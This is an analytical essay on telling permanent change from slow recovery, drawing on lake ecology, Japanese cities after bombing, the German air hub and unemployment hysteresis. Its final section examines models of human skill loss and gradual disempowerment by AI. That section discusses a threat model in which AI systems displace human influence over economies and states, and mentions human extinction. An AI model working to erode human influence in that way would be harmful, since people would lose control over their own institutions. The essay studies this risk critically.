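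Experimenters may not have to wait for the final state, because the direction in which a system first moves after a disturbance is informative. In the phosphorus equation with b = 0.4, the murky equilibrium is at X = 2. If managers lower the phosphorus in a lake at this equilibrium to X = 1, it rises by 10 per cent in the next step. In a lake with b = 0.6, which has no murky equilibrium, phosphorus lowered to X = 1 falls by a further 10 per cent.

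This becomes much harder close to the bifurcation. At X = 1, a lake with b = 0.49 gets 1 per cent dirtier per step and a lake with b = 0.51 gets 1 per cent cleaner. So the test is effective for a deep well but works poorly for a shallow one, where noise is also most likely to settle the question by itself.

If a push changes only part of a system, the system can return to its earlier state even when that state is not stable. For example, if managers remove only the algae from a lake with phosphorus-rich mud, the algae return quickly, even if the murky state is a long transient that will end as the mud loses its phosphorus. A system near a saddle can also return after a push, because a saddle attracts from some directions. A grassland without native plants, for instance, returns to its old condition after most disturbances, and only adding native seed would show whether native plants can spread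 there.

Testing whether a healthy system can be pushed into the damaged state is often quicker than waiting for a damaged one to recover. At Cedar Creek, ecologists could plant European grasses on unfertilised ground and cover some plots with the thick litter found in the old fertilised ones. The earlier experiment in which a native grass displaced these grasses didn't start with that litter. If the European grasses persisted for decades in the plots with litter while native plants took over the others, bistability would become much more likely. If native plants took over all the plots, it would be very unlikely that litter alone keeps the old plots in their present state.

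Paige and colleagues consider such experiments largely infeasible at the scale of most ecosystems of interest, and conservationists would object to damaging a healthy reef to see if it recovers. Tanks and small plots are practical, but they leave out large animals, distant seed sources and many other things that may determine the outcome. Replicate communities can also differ for a long time before they converge, as Fukami and Nakajima's plant communities did.

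### Comparing many places at once

Ecologists often use a survey instead of the experiment. If many places share the same conditions and fall into two distinct groups, the groups may be two stable states. Paige and colleagues give the example of tropical forest and savanna. At intermediate rainfall, satellite images show many places with dense tree cover and many with sparse cover, but few in between. Fire could maintain both states, because it keeps savanna open and spreads poorly under closed forest, where there is little grass to burn. Critics say the places may differ in some other condition.

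*Stochastic regimes can hide the attractors in data* (Arani, Carpenter and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about two-peaked data in general and adds that, depending on its kind, noise can distort the relation between the peaks and the attractors. Inferring attractors from a survey also requires assuming that each place has had time to approach its attractor. Paige and colleagues think coral reefs are unlikely to be in true equilibrium, so this assumption is doubtful for reefs.

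Abbott and Dakos tested how well two clusters in the data indicate two stable states. They simulated two competing species at 2,500 combinations of competition strength and noise, ran each combination 50 times, and counted the clusters in the population sizes. Coexistence was the only stable state when competition was weak, whereas either species could exclude the other when it was strong. Two clusters tended to appear in both cases at similar noise levels (σ of roughly 0.2 to 0.4).

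In the runs with one stable state, noise sometimes drove a species almost to zero. The species then recovered slowly because the system was near a saddle, and these slow recoveries made up the second cluster. Abbott and Dakos had hoped to infer the number of stable states from the amount of noise needed to produce two clusters, but the difference was too small to be much use in practice.

A single cluster in one system's record is also ambiguous, because a bistable lake with little noise could stay in the same state throughout. Davidson and colleagues found a single cluster among 902 lakes, which is better evidence against two states because so many lakes are unlikely to have all ended up on the same side of a threshold.

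### Slowing the ramp and resetting the slow part

If researchers can move the driver out and back more than once, repeating the cycle more slowly can show whether the gap between the two paths comes from lag or bistability. For a lake, this could take centuries.

The test can also falsely indicate bistability. Suppose a plant population declines while conditions are bad and grows when they improve. A slower ramp gives it more time to grow but also more time to decline, so the gap may not shrink. If a few plants survive, holding the driver at its old level for long enough will close the gap.

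When a slow store seems to be responsible, one can reset it, for example by treating a lake with alum, an aluminium compound that locks phosphorus into the mud. The treatment could also push a bistable lake across its threshold, so recovery doesn't by itself show that the lake was only slow, though several doses are more informative than one.

If the algae follow mud phosphorus with a relaxation time of 60 years, locking away half of the excess should shorten recovery by about 42 years. Smaller doses should save less time, in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which they reduce the excess. In a bistable lake, any improvement should be temporary unless the dose is large enough to push the lake across the threshold. The test requires treating similar lakes, or large enclosures within one lake, with different doses that remain effective long enough to compare the results.

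An experiment may reset the obvious slow variable but miss the one that is delaying recovery. Francis and colleagues model a lake where people fish and build houses along the shore. Young fish shelter among fallen trees, which homeowners clear away. After the fish population collapses, recovery can take a long time because new trees have to grow, age and fall into the water. Restocking the lake would replace the fish but not the wood, and if the restocked fish then died out, this could easily be mistaken for evidence of a second stable state.

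### How widely the waiting times vary

When many similar systems leave the same state, the spread of their waiting times contains information that the average does not. In a deep well, noise gives each system about the same chance of escaping every year, no matter how long it has been there, so the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. If the average is 20 years, about 22 per cent of the systems leave within the first five years and about 8 per cent are still there after 50.

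A system passing a ghost makes steady progress instead. If the passage takes 20 years and noise is weak, hardly any systems leave within five years and nearly all leave at around 20 years. Observing about 20 departures would usually be enough to tell whether the spread in departure times is as large as their average or only a third as large. It is hard to find 20 similar lakes that started together, but much easier to find 20 people who stopped practising the same skill.

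This test separates a ghost from a stable state only if the replicates are alike. Nandan and colleagues' cells differed from one another, which may explain part of the wide spread in how long they stayed lopsided. A mixture of systems at different distances from a bifurcation could look much like a set of random escapes.

Other transients can produce an exponential distribution. The delay near a saddle is (1/λ) ln(1/d), and if the starting distance d is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the delays are exactly exponentially distributed. Chaotic transients often end at a nearly constant rate, which also makes their durations roughly exponential. An exponential distribution is therefore evidence against a ghost, but only weak evidence for a stable state.

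Abbott and Dakos measured how long noise took to move their competing species from a stable state to a saddle. The times varied more when there was one stable state than when there were two, so one can't tell how many stable states a system has from how much its escape times vary. This result doesn't contradict the theory about ghosts, because these were all escapes from a stable state.

The average time a system takes to leave its apparent state is more informative if experimenters can change the noise. Moderately stronger noise should make the system leave a strongly stable state far sooner, shorten a crawl-by (slow passage near a saddle) a little, and leave the time taken to pass a ghost attractor almost unchanged. In a laboratory, experimenters could vary the temperature more from day to day while keeping the average the same. In the field, they could compare sheltered sites with exposed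 ones, although these usually differ in other ways.

### An invasion that looked harmless

Most ecologists have only one short record and no replicates. Francis and colleagues simulated such a record for a native species near its full density and a rare invader, with a few new invaders arriving at random. The native-dominated state is a saddle, and the invader eventually takes over, but the early record is nearly flat, so the state looks stable.

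The team simulated four ways of controlling the invader: removing invaders, removing both species, removing invaders while adding natives, and only adding natives. Simulated managers acted whenever the invader's density rose above 0.02, but at most once a year. Adding natives alone did much worse than the rest and required far more frequent action, because it doesn't reduce the invader's numbers. Removing both species worked best, assuming that this leaves fewer invaders behind.

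The researchers then fitted the competition equations to simulated records, falsely assuming that the native-dominated state was stable. In the fitted model, all four methods performed about equally well. A manager would probably have added natives if that took the least work, and the invader would have spread. When the researchers assumed a saddle instead, adding natives correctly came last, although the fitted model could underestimate how much worse it was.

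Standard statistical methods for time series also gave wrong results for the system, and could easily classify the saddle as a stable equilibrium. This is unsurprising, because whether an invader spreads depends on its growth rate when rare, and a record of a few chance arrivals contains very little information about that rate. Sampling more often over the same period would add little, so it would be better to measure the growth of a small group of invaders in an enclosure.

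More independent records also help. If the invader had a 10 per cent chance of taking off at each site during a monitoring programme, 20 independent sites would give an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one takeoff. The sites without a takeoff would show how long the quiet phase can last.

A single time series can be enough to separate a long transient from a second stable state if the system varies a lot on its own, but a nearly flat one provides much less evidence. In *Detecting alternative attractors in ecosystem dynamics*, Saterberg and McCann developed a time-series test for alternative attractors and tried it on simulated and experimental data from planktonic predators and prey. The test could detect alternative attractors when internal factors, such as the interaction between the species, drove the changes.

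Even a convincing result needs repeating. According to Paige and colleagues, John Sutherland, who studied the animals and plants that settle on underwater surfaces, declared in 1974 that "multiple stable points are an undeniable reality" but was later unable to replicate his results.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the original cause is gone and that the driver is now constant, except in the ramp test. In the last three columns, the healthy state is the only stable one.

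| Test | Second stable state | Slow store | Ghost | Crawl-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | No recovery until a rare large disturbance | Gradual recovery | Plateau, then a fairly quick recovery | Plateau, then a fairly quick recovery |
| Look for drift | None on average | Towards recovery, slowing over time | Very slow at first, then faster | Tiny at first, then growing exponentially |
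| Push replicates to both sides of the suspected threshold | Some recover and the rest return to the damaged state | Fast parts return at first, but all recover as the store empties | All recover, sooner if pushed past the slow region | All recover, sooner if the push adds the scarce species |
| Repeat the driver's path more slowly | A gap remains | The gap shrinks towards zero | No lasting gap at the present driver, though one may remain at others | A gap may remain until the driver stops and the system has time to recover |
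| Reset the suspected slow part | Lasting effect only if the reset crosses the threshold | Larger resets save more time | Little effect unless it also moves the system past the slow region | Little effect unless it also adds the scarce species |
| Compare waiting times | Roughly exponential | Similar if the stores are similar | Clustered if the replicates are alike | Depends on the starting points, and can be exponential |
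| Increase the noise moderately | Much shorter average wait | Little change | Little change | Somewhat shorter average wait |

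## How have economists told slow recovery from permanent change?

When the effect of a temporary event fades slowly, economists call it persistence. They call it path dependence when the event moves an economy to a different long-run outcome. Allen and Donaldson (2022), in *Persistence and path dependence*, point out that path dependence requires more than one steady state, so it is the economists' version of bistability.

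Economists can't experiment on whole cities, but wars, borders and recessions have produced large shocks at known dates. Some of these shocks struck many places or people and missed others, so economists can compare the two groups, which ecologists usually can't do.

### Why a single record is not enough

Suppose a recession raises unemployment by 5 percentage points. If 97 per cent of any excess over the old level carries over from one year to the next, unemployment returns to that level with a relaxation time of about 33 years, and about 40 per cent of the rise (0.97³⁰) remains after 30 years. If all of the excess carries over, the rise is permanent.

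With a carry-over of 0.97, 74 per cent of a 5-point rise remains after ten years, and 2 points remain after 30. With a carry-over of 1, all 5 points remain. New shocks also arrive every year and carry over. If these shocks are independent and typically 1 point in size, over 30 years they add a random error of about 4 points in the first case and about 5.5 points in the second. An error of that size could easily hide the 3-point difference between the two cases.

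Estimating the carry-over from the whole series doesn't help much. If the true value is 0.97, an estimate from 30 yearly readings has a standard error of about 0.044, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the true value and 1. Reducing the standard error to half that gap would take about 260 years of readings.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, explain that the usual tests are weak because economists see the series but not the individual shocks. If economists know the timing and size of a large shock, they can measure how much of its effect remains. Places that the shock missed show what would have happened without it.

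### Japanese cities after the bombing

Davis and Weinstein used the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War as such a shock. American bombers targeted 66 cities and destroyed about half the built-up area of a typical target, with the heaviest raids in the last five months of the war. About 80 per cent of the 303 cities in the study were almost untouched. The Americans spared Kyoto because of its historical significance, and Sapporo was largely out of range.

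The two economists asked whether the cities that lost the most people between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. Some cities may have shrunk for reasons unrelated to the war, so the economists used only the part of the change predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per head. A permanent loss would have no effect on later growth, while a full recovery would add one percentage point of later growth for each point of growth lost.

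By 1960, cities had regained about 1.05 points for each point lost. When Davis and Weinstein adjusted for each city's growth rate before the war, the figure was 0.76 by 1960 and 1.03 by 1965. They conclude that the effect of the bombing on relative city size vanished in less than 20 years.

The standard error of the last figure is 0.16, so cities may still have had almost 30 per cent of their loss to recover in 1965. But the result clearly rules out a permanent loss. It also rules out a yearly carry-over of 0.97, at which cities would have regained only 42 per cent of their loss by then. With a known shock and 303 cities, economists could tell slow recovery from permanent change using 18 years of data, which they could hardly do with two centuries of data from a single series.

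Davis and Weinstein attribute the cities' recovery to natural advantages that the bombs left intact, such as a coastal location or flat land, which drew people and firms back. Government spending on reconstruction contributed little. In Tokyo, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Osaka, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent.

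Returning refugees may also explain the recovery, since in most bombed cities far more people had fled than died. But they could not have replaced the dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 per cent and 8.5 per cent of the people. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer, so other people must have moved in or had more children.

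Later evidence from Hiroshima suggests that natural advantages do not fully explain recovery. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data on individual city blocks, reports that the destroyed centre was again the main economic hub within five years. The location's observed characteristics did not explain this. People may have returned to the centre because they expected everyone else to do so. If so, the centre could have re-formed elsewhere, and it returned to the same place partly because people remembered where it had been.

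The recovery of Japanese cities therefore doesn't prove that they had only one stable state. The bombing may also have been too small to push them across a threshold, since most residents survived. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and again found no support for a second equilibrium.

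### Germany's air hub

Germany's main air hub was in Berlin before the Second World War and moved to Frankfurt after the country was divided. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and Industry Location*, treat the division as a shock that reunification later reversed. If geography alone determined the hub's location, it should have returned to Berlin after 1990. The 2007 version of the paper reports no sign of such a return. Redding and his co-authors conclude that the hub had moved from one steady state to another.

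A hub could stay in place because airlines want to fly where passengers can connect to other flights. With 20 routes into one hub, passengers can travel between 210 pairs of cities with at most one change. If the same 20 routes are split evenly between two unconnected hubs, the number falls to 110. An airline that moved a single route from Frankfurt to Berlin would therefore lose most of its connecting passengers, even if Berlin would be just as good a hub once every airline had moved.

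| | Japanese cities | German air hub |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Bombing, mostly within months | Division, for about 40 years |
| Comparison | 303 cities with different amounts of damage | One hub before, during and after division |
| Time observed after the shock ended | 20 years | At most 17 years in the 2007 version |
| Result | Cities regained their relative size | The hub stayed in Frankfurt |
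| Researchers' explanation | Natural advantages survived | More than one steady state is possible |

The German evidence is weaker in two ways. First, there is only one hub, so researchers cannot average out chance events in its history. Second, reunification may not have fully reversed the shock. During 40 years of division, people and firms had settled in West Germany, and by 1990 Berlin had changed greatly from the 1930s. If Frankfurt had become the better site for other reasons, the hub would stay there even with only one steady state. The case for path dependence therefore requires that those other advantages alone be too small to keep the hub in Frankfurt.

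### When a place can have more than one future

Allen and Donaldson's model shows how the same forces can produce either result. In the simple version, each generation chooses where to live, and people prefer places with high wages and pleasant surroundings. A place's population affects its appeal in two ways:

- c is the effect of today's population on today's appeal. Crowding and high rents make it negative, while the higher productivity of large cities pushes it up.
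- h is the effect of the previous generation's population on today's appeal. It is positive if earlier residents left useful houses, sewers or knowledge.

Both are elasticities, so a value of 0.1 means that 10 per cent more people make a place about 1 per cent more appealing. If one small town suffers a temporary loss of population and nothing changes elsewhere, the share of the loss that carries over to the next generation is

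ρ = θh / (1 − θc)

where θ measures how readily people move to more appealing places. Recovery is slower when either c or h is larger.

For the whole country, there is only one long-run distribution of population if

c + h < 0

In that case, a place that has been large for generations is less appealing because of its size, so its size does not sustain itself. If the sum is positive, size makes a place more appealing in the long run and can sustain itself. Some countries would then have several possible long-run outcomes, depending on their geography, and a temporary shock could determine which one occurs.

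In an example with plausible numbers, Allen and Donaldson put the total productivity benefit of size at 0.08. Housing takes about a third of people's spending, so crowding contributes −0.33 to c. If houses last for a full generation, they contribute 0.33 to h. The sum is 0.08, which makes path dependence possible. If less than about three quarters of a house's value survived to the next generation, the sum would be negative and there would be only one long-run outcome.

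If θ is 3.3 and c includes the whole productivity benefit, a single town would still have about 60 per cent of a loss after one generation and 36 per cent after two. Each small town could therefore recover even if the country as a whole had several possible futures. A town that shrinks can refill with people from its neighbours, but less easily if they have shrunk too. An economist who studied only towns that had shrunk alone could wrongly conclude that a whole region would recover.

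The working paper *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* (2020, revised 2022) fits a fuller model to data from 4,975 US counties and parts of counties between 1800 and 2000. Allen and Donaldson paired places with similar populations in 1900, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati. In each of 100 simulations, they gave every place an even chance of having its partner's 1900 productivity instead of its own, and left everything else unchanged.

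A typical place that lost 10 per cent of its population in 1900 because of such a swap was still about 4 per cent smaller in 2000. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its relaxation time would be about 100 years. When the economists ran the simulations further into the future, the swaps had permanent effects for many, but not all, of the values of h that fit the data. The American economy in this model is like the lake with b close to 0.5, where a small error in one number can make slow recovery look like permanent change, or the reverse.

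The estimate also depends heavily on the model. In the original 2020 version, the same 10 per cent loss left a place about 9 per cent smaller a century later, which would mean a relaxation time of about 860 years. One difference is that families in the revised model consider their descendants' prospects when they decide where to live.

A relaxation time of a century is consistent with the quick recovery in Japan because the two shocks differ in length. The model moves in steps of 50 years, so its shock to productivity lasts 50 years, long enough for people to build fewer houses in one place and more in another. The bombing kept people away for only a few years.

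### Graduating in a recession

People can also take a long time to recover from a temporary shock. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) studied people who graduated from college when jobs were scarce. They used records of Canadian graduates from 1982 to 1999 that link each person's education to later employers and earnings.

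Graduates who entered the labour market in a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first, and the gap took ten years to close. If it closed at a steady rate, they lost about 45 per cent of one year's earnings in total.

The earnings loss from graduating in a recession would end with the recession if wages adjusted immediately to current conditions, and would never shrink if a bad start damaged people's careers for good. Oreopoulos and his co-authors found that the loss shrank gradually, as graduates who had started at lower-paying employers moved to better ones. They suggest that recovery is slow because finding a better employer takes time and because of long-term wage agreements. The results held up when they allowed for later recessions and for students choosing when to graduate.

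Graduates differed greatly around the average. More advantaged graduates moved to better firms quickly, while the recession could permanently affect the earnings of less advantaged ones. The word "permanently" needs some care, because the records cover no one for more than about 17 years. Economists would call a gap that takes 60 years to close persistent, but it is permanent for someone who retires after 40 years of work.

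### Unemployment that stayed high

By 1986, unemployment in Western Europe had been rising for about 15 years. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) argued that shocks had much more persistent effects than standard theories could explain. They proposed that a rise in actual unemployment could also raise the equilibrium level, to which unemployment was usually thought to return.

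In their explanation, firms negotiate wages with current employees, the insiders. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and a recession forces it to dismiss ten. When business improves, the other 90 can use their bargaining power to raise their own wages instead of accepting a wage at which the firm would rehire the ten. If only current employees influence wages, employment may stay at 90 until another shock changes it. If the dismissed workers keep some influence, employment will partly recover.

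In the extreme case, where the carry-over is exactly 1, every recession would leave a permanent mark, however small, and every boom could undo some of it. A bistable lake, by contrast, returns to its previous state after a small disturbance. Economists also call the extreme case hysteresis, although it has neither two separate states nor a threshold between them.

Blanchard and Summers describe a second explanation in *Hysteresis in Unemployment*. The long-term unemployed put much less downward pressure on wages than people who have just lost their jobs, so high unemployment can continue when many people have been out of work for a long time.

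The debate revived after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) review the later research and note that output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade. They argue that governments and central banks should respond more strongly to recessions to avoid permanent damage. They also argue that keeping demand high in good times might bring permanent gains.

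Such a gap is hard to interpret because nobody observes what the trend would have been without the crisis. If growth had been about to slow from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year anyway, output would have been about 5 per cent below the old trend after ten years even without a recession. In a *Should-Read* post for Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, the writer says he thinks the lasting damage from the crisis was much smaller than he had feared, but much larger than zero.

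Evidence about the mechanism distinguishes slow recovery from permanent change better than the length of the slump alone. In *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025) separated different causes of recessions and found that some falls in demand permanently reduced employment. Long-term unemployment rose, more people left the labour force, and the least productive workers suffered most. Output per worker hardly changed.

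This fits Blanchard and Summers's second explanation well. But people who leave the labour force eventually reach retirement age, and younger people take their place. Unless those younger people are also less likely to work, the effect should fade over a few decades. The evidence that recessions can reduce employment for a decade or more is therefore stronger than the evidence that employment never recovers.

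### What went with recovery

Both clear recoveries happened through people acting separately. A family could return to a bombed city, and a graduate could move to a better employer, without waiting for others to do the same. They also gained something by moving, such as a home or higher pay. By contrast, an airline that left Frankfurt by itself would have lost connections, and insiders who accepted lower wages would have helped outsiders at their own expense.

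The German shock also lasted much longer. Frankfurt had 40 years to take over Berlin's role, whereas no Japanese city could replace Osaka in a few months. Lasting investments may matter for the same reason. Allen and Donaldson cite research on American places that still benefit, after more than a century, from their role in long-obsolete forms of shipping.

Strong feedback, a long absence and a rival that takes over tend to occur together, so the cases can't show which matters most. Germany's air hub had all three. A short closure of a major hub would help separate their effects. If flights returned as soon as it reopened, that would show that strong feedback alone isn't enough to make a temporary loss permanent.

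## Do models of AI dependence predict permanent loss or slow recovery?

Heavy reliance on AI could be as hard to reverse as the move of Germany's air hub. People may stop practising a skill for decades while AI systems do the work, and a skill that few people still have may be hard to teach. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in a similar way, and that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". They make this argument in words, but other researchers have since written equations for how AI use erodes skills and shared knowledge. We can use these equations to calculate what would happen if people stopped using the AI.

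### What "effectively irreversible" could mean

The phrase could mean that society has a second stable state in which people have little influence, and that it would stay there even if AI use fell back to its old level. It could also mean that people's influence would return by itself but take a century or more. Or it could mean that nobody can or will reduce AI use, so people's influence stays low because the cause is still present, as with the murky water in Lake Christina.

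Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, workers spend their wages on what firms sell, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens, and firms that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. Past oppressive societies depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, but with enough AI that limit on oppression could disappear.

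This is mostly an argument that nobody will be able to remove the cause of dependence. As long as AI is cheaper and better than people, every firm and state has a reason to use it, whatever happened before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which would keep strengthening that cause.

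Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback that might create a second stable state. Companies that profit from AI spend money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes AI harder to limit. There would be two stable states if a society with strong human influence could keep AI use low indefinitely, while a society with the same technology but weak influence could not bring it down. But if competition drives up AI use even where people start with full influence, there is only one stable state, and today's level of influence is a long transient. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, which fits a single stable state slightly better.

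The answer also depends on whether AI use is counted as part of the system, as it did with the foliage in the budworm model. If AI use is an outside driver, people's influence stays low because AI use stays high. If AI use is part of the system and responds to how much influence people have, the same events can be a move into a second stable state.

Slow recovery plays little part in the argument, since it matters only if people reduce AI use at some point. Kulveit and colleagues also consider human extinction plausible, and that would be permanent in any sense.

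### Skill that grows back from almost nothing

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer the most explicit claim that dependence on AI is irreversible. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. People learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at a rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning, for example through schooling. Delegation rises when the AI's skill, K, exceeds H, and when others delegate.

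If K is below 1, the model has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation. Park and colleagues write that after a decade of delegation, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Their equations don't support this. If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

This is positive at every skill level below 1, so full skill is the only stable state and people always recover. With ε = 0.01, getting from zero to half of full skill takes

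time = [ln((0.5 + ε)/0.5) − ln ε] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 4.6/α

Park and colleagues give the timescale as 1/(αε), or 100/α. People would need that long to regain full skill if they kept learning at their initial, very slow rate, but in the model learning speeds up as skill returns.

With α = 0.05, recovery to half skill takes about 92 time units, but Park and colleagues give about 2,000 in their supplement. Elsewhere in the paper they give 77.8, almost exactly the time the equation predicts for people who start with 1 per cent of full skill.

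The length of 92 time units is hard to determine because α has no stated unit. Park and colleagues set α to 0.05 in their simulations, to 1 when they estimate forgetting rates, and to 0.013 when they fit the model to school test scores. In the simulations, 92 units would be less than two years if the time unit is a week, and 92 years if it is a year.

No unit of time makes a decade of delegation take centuries to recover from, at least if recovery means getting back to half skill. With the simulations' forgetting rate of 0.03, recovery from zero skill would take 200 years if the unit were about 2.2 years. But a decade would then be less than five units, and people who delegated everything for that long would keep 87 per cent of their skill. Similarly, if the unit for the rates from the test scores is a year, recovery from zero to half skill takes about 350 years, but people lose only 4 per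 cent of their skill in a decade of full delegation.

People would still look stuck early in a recovery. With α = 0.05, people who start from zero have regained about 2 per cent of full skill after 20 time units and 10 per cent after 50. Recovery is slow at first because they start close to an unstable equilibrium, like the lake in which a few surviving plants slowly multiply.

In the model, people who partly give up AI partly recover their skill. At the rates used in the simulations, people who permanently delegate half their tasks end up with a skill of about 0.41, and people who delegate a quarter end up at about 0.80, whatever their starting skill. The model has only one stable skill level for any fixed amount of delegation below 100 per cent.

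The dependent state is therefore stable only while AI remains available and people are free to choose it. Even then, part of the stability comes from imitation. In the equations, a society that delegates everything keeps doing so even if K falls to zero, because everyone copies everyone else. Real people probably wouldn't keep using a useless AI just because others did.

If K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable, so the model is no longer bistable. Full dependence is then the only long-run outcome, and skill stays low because a better AI is always available. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar situation.

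Park and colleagues stress a different threshold, a sharp fall in skill once K passes about 0.85, which they found by simulating 100 people for 200 steps. They attribute it to random fluctuations that push people across the unstable threshold before K reaches 1. But the simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. The 0.85 threshold may partly reflect this starting point. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and say that the evidence so far supports their forgetting rates but not the existence of two stable states.

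### A permanent loss that depends on one exponent

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. This capacity, z, changes according to

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

where s is the amount of exploratory work that people do, such as diagnosing a fault or testing alternatives. Exploration builds capacity at a rate set by η, and capacity decays at a rate set by ρ when people don't explore. In Battu's main example η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2, and AI use at intensity a reduces exploration to s = 0.85 − 0.6a.

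Without AI, capacity has stable equilibria at 0 and about 0.954, with an unstable threshold at about 0.046. As AI use grows, the threshold rises and the upper equilibrium falls. They meet at z = 0.5 when s is 0.5, at an AI intensity of about 0.58. Above that intensity, capacity always declines towards zero.

This is a saddle-node bifurcation, so it leaves a ghost. When exploration is a small amount δ below 0.5, the delay is about π/√δ. At an AI intensity of 0.6, δ is 0.01, so the delay is about 31 time units. Capacity stays fairly close to 0.5 for most of that time, so an observer could easily conclude that society had adjusted to AI at a lower but stable level.

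If people then give up AI completely, capacity recovers as long as it is still above 0.046. The table, calculated from the full equation, shows how long a society that starts at the high equilibrium takes to fall to 0.046.

| AI intensity | Exploration (s) | Time until giving up AI no longer restores capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 or less | 0.50 or more | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 12 |
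| 0.8 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.1 |

Battu's numbers are illustrative, and the time unit has no fixed length. With ρ = 1, capacity has a relaxation time of one unit when nobody explores. If one unit is five years, a society that uses AI at full intensity has about 26 years before the loss becomes permanent. Battu also simulates a rise and fall in AI use after which capacity does not recover. If the same rise and fall happened fast enough, capacity would never get near 0.046 and would recover.

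A partial reduction has to come sooner. If AI intensity falls only from 1 to 0.5, capacity must still be above 0.29 at that point to recover, and it drops below 0.29 after about 2.2 time units.

Near the threshold, it would take a long time after giving up AI to tell whether the loss is permanent. A society with a capacity of 0.05 recovers and one with 0.04 declines to zero, but at first both change by less than 0.001 per time unit. The society that recovers needs about 18 time units to reach 0.5, more than three times as long as the decline took at full AI use. Battu proposes an experiment that withdraws AI from people after different lengths of exposure and randomly assigns some of them to retraining. It could detect the threshold, but would have to run for a long time near it.

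All of this requires γ to be above 1. With γ = 1, people learn in proportion to z(1 − z), as in Park and colleagues' model without ε. Full AI use then lowers capacity to 0.25, where it stays. If people give up AI, capacity is back above 0.9 in about 1.2 time units. Between 1 and 2, the exact value matters enormously:

| γ | Capacity below which giving up AI fails to restore it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 |
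| 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | None |

For practical purposes, then, an exponent only slightly above 1 would make the loss as reversible as an exponent of 1. Battu justifies γ above 1 by pointing out that rebuilding a weak capability often requires mentors, working routines and institutional memory. This is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate how large γ is, and the paper contains no measurement of it.

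For individuals, γ = 2 is hard to believe. It implies that someone with 1 per cent of full capacity learns more than a thousand times more slowly than someone with 50 per cent, whereas beginners in most skills improve quickly. It is more plausible for a profession, but only if each experienced worker trains fewer newcomers when there are fewer colleagues, for instance because training programmes close when they can't find enough teachers. If each experienced worker can train a fixed number of newcomers, growth is proportional to the number of experienced workers and γ is 1.

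Outside help would also weaken the trap, since people can regain some skill from textbooks, retired specialists and places that never adopted AI. In Battu's equation, adding a constant inflow of capacity removes the low stable state that remains after people give up AI, provided the inflow exceeds about 0.0017 per time unit. That is about 0.3 per cent of the fastest rate at which the society can build capacity by itself. With an inflow just above that level, recovery could take a very long time because it would pass a ghost near z = 0.02.

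Battu describes another way a society could get stuck, even if it loses only part of its capacity, z. An outdated routine is like a well that holds a ball, and people with less capacity shake the ball less strongly. The average time to escape grows roughly exponentially with 1/z. If the exponent is 3 when z is 0.95, it is 5.7 when z is 0.5, so people stay with the outdated routine about 15 times as long. This applies for any value of γ, and recovery of capacity would reverse it.

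It is also uncertain whether AI use raises or lowers capacity. Battu notes that an AI system could increase exploration by asking users for their own diagnosis first, or by offering competing explanations to test. More AI use would then raise capacity.

### When people choose how much to delegate

In Battu's model, AI use is an outside driver. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let it respond to experience:

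dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

A person has skill θ and delegates a share p of tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. The squared terms are the average losses from mistakes, so the person delegates more when the AI makes smaller mistakes. Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and κ sets how fast habits change.

If the share of tasks delegated to AI, p, is fixed, skill has a single stable level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates half their tasks ends up with a skill of one third. Someone who stops using AI returns to full skill from any level above zero, but takes about 5.6 time units to get from 1 per cent of full skill to half.

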